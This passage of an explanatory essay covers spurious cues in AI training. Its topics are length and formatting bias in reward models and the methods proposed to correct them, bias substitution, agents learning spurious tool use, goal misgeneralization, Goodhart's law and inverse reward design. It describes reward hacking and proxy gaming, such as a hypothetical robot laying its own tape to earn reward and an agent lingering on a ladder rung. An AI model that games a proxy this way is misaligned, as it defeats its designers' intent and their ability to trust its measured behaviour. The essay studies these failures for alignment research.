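Bu and colleagues also trained a chatbot with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the corrected chatbots' answers with those of the chatbot trained with the uncorrected reward model. The chatbot trained with balanced data won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 261 for the uncorrected chatbot and 198 before this stage of training. The chatbot trained with the adaptive method also wrote shorter answers than the uncorrected one but won 37% to 28%, so even if GPT-4o also favors longer answers,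 that can't fully explain the results.

The adaptive method scores an answer as

quality + *w*(*x*) × length score,

where the model estimates the weight *w*(*x*) from the question. It can therefore give length more weight for "Explain to me like I'm five" than for a question about what makes garlic spicy. In all five of Bu and colleagues' comparisons, which covered different datasets and base models, it was more accurate than either blanket correction. It beat the uncorrected reward model in only two of them, so letting the question decide reduced the cost of correction but often didn't remove it.

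Correcting every score for length doesn't always look harmful. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* describes a method that uses answers of similar length to estimate how much of a score comes from length, then subtracts that part. The method improved performance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by an average of 3.11 points across 33 models.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried the same method on RM-Bench, which separates comparisons by style. For one reward model, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the better answer had the plainer style, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when it had the more elaborate style. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. How much a correction appears to help therefore depends heavily on how often a benchmark's better answers are the plainer ones.

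### More words or more information?

Long answers usually contain more information, so a preference for information can look like a preference for length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate the two. They propose that the quality a judge sees in an answer depends on a sum:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer, based on qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness, and it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

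The researchers tested the idea on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers it wrote. GPT-4 evidently did not reward length alone. Answers pasted three times, which made them longer without adding information, won less than half the time against the originals. Illogical, contradictory or toxic answers also lost, even when they contained about as much information as the originals. When the researchers asked for more detail, information and win rates both rose.

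Hu and colleagues then compared human judgements with a "length-controlled" win rate, which uses a statistical model to remove the effect of length from GPT-4's verdicts:

| Request to the model | Win rate according to people | GPT-4's ordinary win rate | GPT-4's length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

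The correction moved every figure further from the human figure. It gave concise answers more than three times the win rate people gave them, probably because it removed credit for information that people wanted. If the corrected figure is meant to estimate a win rate at equal length, rather than predict which answer people like better, readers shouldn't treat it as a measure of which model is more useful.

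Hu and colleagues wrote new reference answers in five length ranges, from under 200 words to 800–1,000, and compared each answer with a reference of similar length. People then preferred the concise answers 29.6% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 28.4% of the time. Matching lengths also gives a better picture of how training changes a chatbot. For three sizes of one model, preference training raised win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 points on the original test and by 3.2 to 7.0 points with matched lengths, so most of the improvement did not come from longer answers.

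But one of Hu and colleagues' own examples shows a gap in the theory. Asked whether a tweet was offensive, a model gave a rambling answer of more than 575 words. GPT-4 preferred it to a shorter answer, but people didn't. The rambling answer may well contain more information in the entropy sense, since new sentences are hard to predict even when nobody needs them. Entropy doesn't measure whether the information is useful for answering the question. The experiments show that desirability and information both matter, but not that the two add up as the formula suggests.

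### What should the score ignore?

Every correction method requires a decision about what the reward model should ignore. Methods from 2025 and 2026 differ noticeably in how this decision is made.

Wang and colleagues treat length as entirely incidental. Their method, causal regularization, builds on the counterfactual invariance of Veitch and colleagues, in which changing an irrelevant variable never changes the prediction. The researchers group answers by length and add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

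−E[log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l))] + λ Σ MMD(*P*_m, *P*_m′).

Here *y*_w is the answer people chose and *y*_l the one they rejected. *P*_m is the distribution of scores in length group *m*, MMD measures the distance between two distributions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method pushes short and long answers towards the same distribution of scores.

As with the comedies and horror films, that is a mistake if the long answers in the data are better on average. A second version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers, so longer answers can still score higher overall if people chose them more often.

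Wang and colleagues report that their approach reduced biases involving length, flattery, misleading concepts and demographic groups. They say it teaches "true" causal relations, but they define "true" in a footnote as "the user's belief about what is true". The person using the method therefore decides whether length is irrelevant.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set a narrower target. They want length to make no difference to the reward once correctness is fixed, and say their aim is "not global length neutrality". They prepared three answers to each of a set of grade-school maths problems: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477. A good reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

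An older reward model did no better than guessing when the answers had ordinary lengths, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models preferred a wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

To reduce the gap, Fein and colleagues compared the model's internal activity for padded and unpadded correct answers. They scaled the average difference to length 1 to get a direction **p**, then replaced each internal state **h** with **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**, which removes the part along **p**. This reduced both the preference for padding and the penalty against it, without lowering accuracy on the unpadded answers. The method also worked for expressions of uncertainty, but flattery was harder to capture with a single direction.

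Maths suits this target because a correct answer can be short or long. The target is less informative for a request for travel advice, where there may be no fixed notion of correctness and a longer answer may cover something important.

Shinoda and colleagues treat five features as incidental: length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type, and how many words an answer shares with the question. For each feature, they find the neurons whose activity follows it most closely, then replace that activity with a typical value. Treating shared words as incidental seems doubtful, since an answer to a question about kettles has to mention kettles.

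Editing the two reward models raised their accuracy on RewardBench by less than 0.2 points. On RM-Bench comparisons where the better answer was the plainer one, accuracy rose by 1.9 points for one model and fell by 0.8 for the other. But the method largely avoided the trade-off that length penalties cause. Chatbots trained with the edited models had higher length-controlled win rates in all four tests, and their answers stayed almost as long.

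Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, list seven incidental attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and flattery. Their method learns a correction for each attribute, then applies those that seem most relevant to a new dataset. It needs the answers and their scores, but not people's choices. It edits only the reward model's last layer and limits how much each correction may reduce accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

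Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks. The largest gain came on 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would score 100% on this benchmark. The average score rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is a large improvement but no better than random guessing. Because the benchmark has no cases in which people preferred the longer answer, it can't show how the edits affect accuracy in those cases.

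Liu and colleagues' results with trained chatbots are more informative. Claude Sonnet 5 rated answers from two chatbots, comparing versions trained with the original reward model and with the edited one. For one chatbot, the edited model raised average quality from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10 and shortened answers from 331 words to 285. For the other, quality was almost unchanged and answers shrank from 318 words to 291. At least in these tests, editing the reward model seems to have removed mainly padding from the answers.

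Some researchers change the training data instead. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate pairs of answers designed to separate quality from verbosity. Bharadwaj and colleagues add examples in which the answer with more of a suspect feature is worse, which reduced the model's average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. They want the model to prefer each feature as often as people do, so a preference for lists is a problem only if it differs from people's. This allows helpful lists, but it also preserves any tendency people have to prefer lists that only look impressive.

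### Shorter and more confident

Removing one bias can strengthen the effect of another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B, with a penalty on long answers. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four chatbots at each setting. The penalty shortened the answers, but the chatbots also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With no penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty was responsible.

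An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model adds bonuses for length and confidence to the true quality of an answer, and a system picks the highest score:

| Answer | True quality | Length bonus | Confidence bonus | Total | Total without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, cautious and correct | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Short, cautious and correct | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
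| Short, confident and wrong | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With both bonuses, the system picks a correct but needlessly long answer. Removing the length bonus makes it pick the wrong answer, because the length bonus had been outweighing the confidence bonus. The correction would still appear to work perfectly on a benchmark that only compared long cautious answers with short cautious ones.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that even well-chosen benchmarks have this problem. A benchmark scores a fixed collection of answers, while a chatbot in training writes new ones in response to the corrected reward. A correction that removes the bias can therefore look the same on the benchmark as one that shifts the effect to another bias, or one that goes too far and makes the answers worse. This can happen even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer.

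They surveyed 30 published works on mitigation and found that none reported the evidence needed to rule out the bad outcomes. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward from at least two starting models, then reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. Liu and colleagues' later study partly meets this standard. Flattery fell in both of their trained chatbots, but the reported ratings don't cover confidence.

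The proof doesn't show how often one bias replaces another, and the experiment with the length penalty used one small chatbot and one reward model. What counts as a bias is also somewhat uncertain. Lamparth and colleagues use a version of the conditional-independence definition, so whether a feature is spurious depends on which other features they list. Length may add nothing if the list includes the amount of useful information, but otherwise it can stand in for that information and count as relevant.

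### A request for answer tags

Some formatting cues come from the user instead of the chatbot. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied an instruction to put the final answer between two tags so that software can find it. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to use web search and a program that runs Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually benefit from code. The reward depended only on the final answer.

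In one training run, every factual question included the request for answer tags and no maths problem did. Other runs replaced the request with a label naming a web index or with the word "reference". The researchers then tested the trained agents on new maths problems from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems. They presented each problem with and without the cue and counted how often the agents searched the web.

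| Cue paired with factual questions | Searches on DeepMath, with and without the cue | Searches on GSM8K, with and without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Request for answer tags | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |
| Web-index label | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| "Reference" label | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |

The request for tags raised the search rate by 21.7 percentage points on DeepMath and 9.5 on GSM8K. In agents trained without any cue, the same request raised it by less than two points on either dataset.

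The agent can ignore what a search finds, so searching doesn't necessarily spoil the answer. But on GSM8K, the agent trained with tagged questions got 81.6% of problems right when they included the request and 93.4% when they didn't. An agent trained without the cue scored 89.2% in both cases.

The researchers also paired cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a code notebook, with the maths problems. These cues caused few unnecessary uses of Python on factual questions. During training, the agent's accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths had barely changed. Yang and colleagues suggest that a cue can trigger a tool only after the agent has learned to use that tool well. The cue's meaning also seems to matter, because programming cues paired with factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points.

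The effect also depended on the strength of the association. When 80% of the examples with the request for tags were factual questions, the request still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, it had no effect. Yang and colleagues trained only one agent per condition, so the exact threshold may not hold elsewhere.

The request for tags is a legitimate cue for how to write the answer, and the agent should obey it, but it is incidental to whether the agent should search the web. Labeling the request itself as spurious, or training the agent to ignore it, would therefore be a mistake. The test has to compare the agent's searches with and without the request and allow the tags to change, because requiring identical output would fail an agent for following instructions.

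Yang and colleagues' remedy targets the decision to search. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, labels each tool call as necessary or unnecessary, and the agent loses half a point for each unnecessary call. With this penalty, the effect of the request on searches fell to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy on the maths problems held up. But the researchers report these results only for maths, where an agent that stopped searching altogether would do just as well.

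The judge is also instructed to count a tool as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it, so using one to double-check an answer counts as unnecessary. Developers who want their agent to check its work would have to change that instruction, or the penalty would train the agent to stop checking.

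## When does a legitimate cue stop being safe to follow?

A cue that is a good guide to the right decision can later stop being one. How much harm follows depends largely on whether the system treats the cue as evidence, which better evidence can override, or as an end, which it pursues whatever else it learns.

### One parcel or a hundred

In one version of the warehouse, a technician marks the loading arm's reach with yellow tape. Suppose a tester moves the tape ten metres away and sends in two robots with 100 parcels each. Both put their first parcel on the tape, where the arm can't reach it, and a red light on the arm shows that it hasn't picked anything up. The first robot takes its next parcel to the conveyor, sees the light turn green and delivers the rest there. The second robot puts its other 99 parcels on the tape too.

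If the tester had stopped after one parcel, or switched off the light, the two robots would have behaved the same way. A single conflict test shows only which cue the system follows before it has learned anything about the result. To find out whether the system treats the cue as evidence, the tester has to show it the consequences of its choice and let it choose again.

Even where the painted square defines the drop zone, a robot that kept adding to the pile after the packers stopped coming would be following the rule without serving its purpose.

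### Following the wrong leader

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, report a test in which an agent can observe its rewards as it acts. The agent moves around a simulated landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It isn't told the order, but it gains a point for entering a correct sphere and loses a point for entering a wrong one.

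Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, had trained this agent to learn from others. With five spheres, a random order has only a 1 in 12 chance of being right. But in training, a scripted expert that knew the order was often present for part of the episode. The agent got no reward for the act of following the expert, but it learned to follow, and to remember the route after the expert left, because that was an easy way to earn points.

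Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and kept losing points. It scored far lower than an agent moving at random, which would usually score 0 or 1.

In their description of the intended behavior, the agent also starts by following the anti-expert. The first sphere always earns a point, so the first sign of trouble is the penalty at the second, after which the agent should stop following and explore. It was therefore acceptable for the agent to treat the anti-expert's path as evidence of the order at first, but it was wrong not to revise after the penalty. A test that ended at the second sphere would not have distinguished this agent from the ideal one.

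Bhoopchand and colleagues had already seen similar behavior. In one episode, the partner showed a correct route for 900 steps and then a wrong one, and the agent kept following. In another, the partner showed a wrong route and left, and the agent kept repeating the route alone, so it wasn't merely staying close to its partner.

The agent may have valued copying for its own sake, but an agent that was completely certain of its partner's expertise would act the same way, since no number of penalties could change that belief. It had little reason to doubt its partner, because it had trained only with near-perfect experts. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of partners, including clumsy ones and ones with different objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy and when. They didn't test this remedy, but it should help under either explanation, because the agent would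 then lose points during training for copying a bad partner.

People seem to copy more selectively. In an experiment reported in *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (2022), participants copied bots that appeared to be doing well, but only when the participants' own scores weren't high.

### How soon should a system change its mind?

A cue can still be worth following after one penalty. Suppose 99% of partners are experts who choose a wrong sphere on 5% of visits, and the other 1% are wrong every time. Before any penalty, the odds are 99 to 1 that the partner is an expert. Each penalty multiplies the odds by 0.05, so they fall to about 5 to 1 after the first, 1 to 4 after the second and 1 to 80 after the third. An agent could reasonably follow such a partner to another sphere after one penalty, but not for the rest of the episode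 if the penalties continue.

Agents can make this kind of calculation. *Learning to Trust* (2025) describes agents that receive a suggestion at every step and track the probability of each of five levels of adviser quality. They did about as well as agents that knew the adviser's true quality from the start. Agents that didn't model the adviser's quality did well with good advice but badly with poor advice.

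In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether language models adjust their reliance on a partner. They wrote 36 pairs of situations. Within each pair, the model's earlier actions were the same, but the evidence about the partner, or the process that produced that evidence, differed. The best next action changed in 31 pairs and stayed the same in five. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action in both situations of every pair. Three other models changed their action exactly when they should have, but didn't always choose the right one. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the three, chose correctly in both situations in 31 of the 36 pairs.

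In one task, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after the partner failed. Sonnet and Gemini 3.8 Flash responded to the evidence but chose too much protection in both cases, with a performance contract after success and a more protective guaranteed contract after failure. Some models also paid for checks that couldn't affect their later decisions. A test for revision should therefore examine what the system does next, as well as whether it changes its choice.

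Chu and Huang's tasks state all the rules and costs, so they are easier in one respect than the sphere task, where the agent has to notice that its usual approach has stopped working. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that language models made poor use of other models' track records and relied too much on those models' opinions, even when they were wrong.

The feedback also has to show which cue failed. In another of Chu and Huang's tasks, the model can rely on one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both has a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 instead of 1.860), but the model then learns only that at least one route worked, not which. Over all three decisions, starting with one adviser has the lower average cost (8.681 instead of 9.282), because knowing whether a particular adviser was right improves the later choices.

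When someone gets no feedback, their continued reliance on a cue is only weak evidence that they value the cue for its own sake. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people took advice from language models, some of which were consistently unhelpful. Participants who learned the true answers adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice, while those who didn't showed no significant adjustment. The second group presumably wanted correct answers just as much, but had no good way to tell that the advice was bad.

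### Spare keys and spare shields

Some cues point to things that are useful for reaching the goal, and a system can start collecting these things for their own sake. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a maze game, Keys and Chests, in which an agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, but is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

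The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys could never open anything. This delayed its reward without increasing it. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn because the agent encountered keys more often than rewards.

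It can be sensible for an agent to collect spare keys. A spare is worth fetching if the chance of needing it, multiplied by the value of the chest it would open, is greater than the points lost on the detour. If a chest is worth 10 points and there is a 10% chance that another one lies around the corner, a spare key justifies losing at most one point. Once the agent can see that it has a key for every remaining chest, another key has no value because there is no chance of needing it.

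Caution can't explain everything the agent did. The game displays the keys the agent already holds in a corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these displayed keys and left chests unopened.

Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld gives a clearer comparison. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so they learned to collect shields. In 200-step test episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept gathering shields when they could have been gathering apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had also seen periods without monsters, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

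The agents trained on short episodes shifted partly towards apples, so shields hadn't completely replaced apples as the goal. Shah and colleagues describe a range of possible goals, from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are present. A tester can place an agent in this range by removing the monsters and measuring how many shields it still collects.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) applies a related idea to the preferences that language models express. Each of its 20 scenarios has two starting states and two final outcomes, with a given probability of getting from each start to each outcome. If a model values a starting state only as a means, its rating of that state should depend on the outcomes the state is likely to lead to. Larger models fitted this pattern better. The fit disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so the pattern probably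 reflects what the models have learned about cause and effect. However, the ratings don't show whether a model would stop pursuing a means during a long task.

### Stuck at the top of the ladder

In the keys and shields games, the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong thing from it. Designers can also reward a means by mistake, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a small mistake can be enough to ruin the result. With some numbers added, their example works like this:

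1. An agent begins in a waiting state, where it earns nothing. Each attempt to leave has a 1% chance of taking it to a halfway state.
2. The halfway state costs one point per step. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal, which earns 100 points and sends it back to the waiting state.
3. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 points per step.
4. Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives five points for each step in the halfway state. A full round appears to earn 105 points, or 1.03 per step, while staying halfway appears to earn five per step.

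An agent that maximizes the mistaken reward therefore stays halfway forever and loses a point of true reward at every step. This is the worst possible result, even though the error is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, because the agent can stay in the halfway state but can reach the goal only rarely. Marklund and colleagues prove this only for this small example, but they expect the problem wherever valuable goals are hard to revisit and less rewarding steps towards them are easy to repeat.

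They cite an agent that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward function based on human feedback. The agent had to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level, but it stayed on the top rung. People had probably favoured clips in which it climbed the ladder because they expected it to go on to the key, but the reward function rewarded being on the ladder whether or not the agent went any further.

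### Three ways a floor marking can fail

Even a painted square that defines the drop zone can become unsafe to follow, in at least three ways.

A legitimate cue can stop being safe to follow when the convention behind it changes. On Monday, the manager announces that green squares now mark drop zones and yellow ones mark places to keep clear. The yellow square looks the same as it did on Friday, but parcels left there are now in the way. A robot that can see whether packers collect its parcels could notice the change. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant with a similar problem. It learned before the COVID-19 pandemic that Alice met her friends in restaurants, and it keeps suggesting restaurants even after she asks for a video call, which should have been enough to make it stop.

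**Someone fakes the marking to mislead the robot.** A thief paints a yellow square beside the back door and takes each parcel as it arrives. The parcels disappear as promptly as if packers had collected them, so even a robot that checks the results of its choices can't detect the theft this way. It needs information that the thief doesn't control, such as the packers' own count of parcels received.

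**The robot alters the marking.** Suppose the robot carries yellow tape to repair worn lines, and its reward depends on parcels being inside a yellow square. It could tape a square beside the shelves and leave every parcel there. A square is normally good evidence of where packers are waiting because staff put it there for them, but the packers don't move to a square the robot has taped. The robot should therefore not count a cue as evidence if its own actions produced it.

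These failures overlap with a well-known classification of how measures fail when people or machines try to maximize them. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises this classification. In the causal type, changing the measure does not change the goal, as when the robot lays its own tape. In the adversarial type, someone games the measure, as the thief does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also uses "adversarial" for a system that manipulates the measure, so the robot could belong to both types.

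### Searching for the highest score

Optimizing for a cue can also make it fail, even when nobody changes the convention or touches the marking. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity used for control "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players. Optimization can also push a system into extreme cases where the usual relation between the cue and the goal no longer holds.

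Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, state the mechanism as

*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *M* is the proxy, *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy between them. Optimizing the proxy means keeping only cases in which *M* is very high. Such cases can have a high *G*, a high *ξ* or both. What happens to the goal depends on which of the two is more likely to produce extreme values.

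Suppose a robot scores delivery spots by how much they look like a good drop zone. Each spot's true quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, and all ten values are equally common. For 999 spots in 1,000, the score equals the true quality. For the other one, a yellow wrapper or a reflection adds an enormous error of random size, unrelated to the true quality. The robot chooses the spot with the highest score.

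| Number of spots compared | Chance that at least one has an enormous error | Average true quality of the chosen spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 7.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 5.5 |

At first, comparing more spots helps the robot find a good one. As it compares even more, it increasingly picks spots that were scored wrongly. With 10,000 spots, its choice is no better than random, even though the same scoring method is still exactly right for 99.9% of spots. A tester who checked 100 random spots would probably find no errors.

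The effect isn't inevitable. If *G* and *ξ* both follow bell curves centred on zero and *G* varies more, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that raising the proxy continues to raise the goal. For a very high threshold *m*, the average goal among cases with *M* above *m* is approximately

*m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* is the variance of the discrepancy and *c* is their covariance, which measures how they vary together. With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the goal rises by about 0.8 for every unit added to the threshold. The correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases still falls towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case, since the goal keeps improving anyway.

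Optimization can also make things worse than no optimization. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which too much optimization is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong law in which large discrepancies between the proxy and the goal tend to occur when the goal is low. The goal averages 1 before selection but, with one choice of settings, only about 0.0025 among cases where the proxy exceeds 20. In the warehouse, this could happen if the spots that most confused the robot's camera were also the worst places for a parcel.

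*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar turning point during training. At first, changes that raise the proxy reward may also raise the true reward. Eventually the agent reaches a limit on what is possible in its environment and can raise the proxy further only by changing direction, which may lower the true reward. This happens less often the closer the proxy is to the true reward. So a cue that worked under light optimization, such as choosing the better of two answers, may not remain reliable over thousands of rounds of training, as the reward models that favour lists illustrate.

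### When "the cue was legitimate" is an excuse

Tolerating these cues is dangerous because, after almost any failure, a developer can find something reasonable that the system was following. The sphere agent was learning from others, the key collector was preparing to open chests, and the pneumonia detector was using real differences between hospitals. If that were always enough to excuse the failure, no shortcut test could count against a system.

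Following a cue is defensible only under the conditions that made the cue legitimate. For the sphere agent, those conditions held for the first two spheres. After that, the agent had evidence that its partner was wrong but kept following it. A tester can rebut the defence by showing that the system received clear feedback, had the time and ability to act differently, and still followed the cue.

A system might keep following a cue simply because it can't do anything else, and comparing it with similar systems can help settle whether that is so. In Monster Gridworld, the agents trained for 100 steps stopped seeking shields when the monsters were gone, which shows that agents of the same design can learn to stop. That makes it hard to defend the other agents' shield-seeking as unavoidable caution, though their shorter training explains why they went wrong.

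Using a means where it can't help is also strong evidence against the excuse. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples in which it legitimately asked for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Although every example had included questions, the prompt also told it to give the result once all the values were known, so there was enough information to show that the question was pointless.

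If a system has changed the cue it follows, the burden of proof should be on those defending its behaviour. For example, if a robot tapes its own square beside the shelves, that square isn't evidence of where the packers are. The robot's developers would need to show that staff had authorised it to choose the drop zone.

The sphere agent had never encountered bad partners, so it is understandable that it followed the anti-expert. But this may not excuse the people who deploy such an agent. Its developers knew which partners it had trained with, and anyone who deploys it among unreliable partners is responsible for first checking whether it can stop following them.

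## How can the designers' intention be established and tested?

A tester can ask the designers whether the yellow square matters, but they may not have a ready answer if they wrote the reward function, instruction and floor plan without thinking about a repainted square. Researchers have developed ways to infer more about designers' intentions from what they have already written, and to find the questions they still need to answer.

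### Reading the reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence of its designers' intention. It uses the reward function they wrote and the environment they wrote it for to calculate an estimate of what they actually wanted.

The main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the training environment. Let *r* be the written reward, *g* the true goal and *M* the training environment. Let *V*(*r*, *g*) be the average score, judged by *g*, of a robot that pursues *r* in *M*. The probability that a designer with goal *g* writes *r* is then

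P(*r* | *g*, *M*) = exp(β*V*(*r*, *g*)) / *Z*(*g*),

where *Z*(*g*) is the sum of exp(β*V*) over all the rewards the designer could have written. The number β describes the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks a reward at random, and a higher β makes good choices more likely. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each goal:

P(*g* | *r*, *M*) ∝ P(*g*) exp(β*V*(*r*, *g*)) / *Z*(*g*).

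P(*g*) is how likely the goal seemed before anyone read the reward function.

Suppose an engineer's code gives the parcel robot one point for leaving a parcel beside the conveyor. The true goal could be to leave parcels there, on the yellow square or at a spot in the aisle. All three are equally likely beforehand, and the engineer could have written a reward for any of them. Let β be 2, and suppose the robot carries out any reward perfectly.

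In the usual warehouse, the square is beside the conveyor, so the conveyor reward and the square reward lead to the same deliveries. An engineer who wanted parcels on the square would write the conveyor reward with probability e²/(e² + e² + 1), or about 0.47. The probability is the same for an engineer who wanted them beside the conveyor. For one who wanted them in the aisle, it is 1/(1 + 1 + e²), or about 0.11. The results are in the top row of this table, rounded to whole percentages:

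| The engineer wrote the conveyor reward for | Goal is the conveyor | Goal is the square | Goal is the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual warehouse | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| A warehouse with the square by the far door | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Both warehouses, one at a time | 86% | 12% | 3% |

In the usual warehouse, the code mentions only the conveyor, but that is no reason to prefer the conveyor to the square. The same line is much stronger evidence that the engineer meant the conveyor if it was written for a warehouse where the conveyor and the square were apart. The bottom row uses an idea from *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and a program combines the rewards, treating each as separate evidence of what the designers intend.

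Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method, inverse reward design, in a simulated grid world. A robot had to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and its designer forgot to mention lava because the training map had none. In one version, two sensors always agreed about the terrain in training, but in the test only one of them identified certain cells as the target. A robot that took the written reward literally might head for those cells. The robot using inverse reward design treated a reward based on the other sensor as equally likely to be the intended one, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

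It did this by choosing the route whose lowest score across the likely goals was highest. This caution works when some option is good under every likely goal. Once the staff have moved the yellow square, there is no such option, because a parcel on the square scores nothing if the goal is the conveyor, and vice versa. Caution can also make a robot avoid good things that its designers forgot to mention, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the method to be more useful for asking the designer follow-up questions.

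The list of candidate goals also has to include the true one, or something close to it. If the engineer wants parcels wherever the packers are waiting, and nobody puts that on the list, the calculation can't find it. The experiments used only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and the method did worse when the reward relied on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava. The model of the designer is also simple, because it treats mistakes as independent, whereas an engineer who forgets that floors get repainted will probably forget it in every warehouse.

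### Finding the right question

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, start from labelled examples instead of a reward function. Their method, DivDis, needs the usual training data and some unlabelled data from the place where the system will work. It trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which acts as a separate rule:

1. Every head learns to give the right labels on the training data.
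2. At the same time, the heads learn to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled data.
3. The program picks out the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them.
4. The designers keep the head that agrees with the most of these labels.

To make the heads independent, DivDis minimizes their mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. Disagreement alone would not be enough, because one head could give the opposite of the other's answer on every new example while both still used the same cue. Suppose each of two heads answers "left" half the time. Their mutual information is 1 bit if they always agree or always disagree, and zero if they agree on a random half of the examples.

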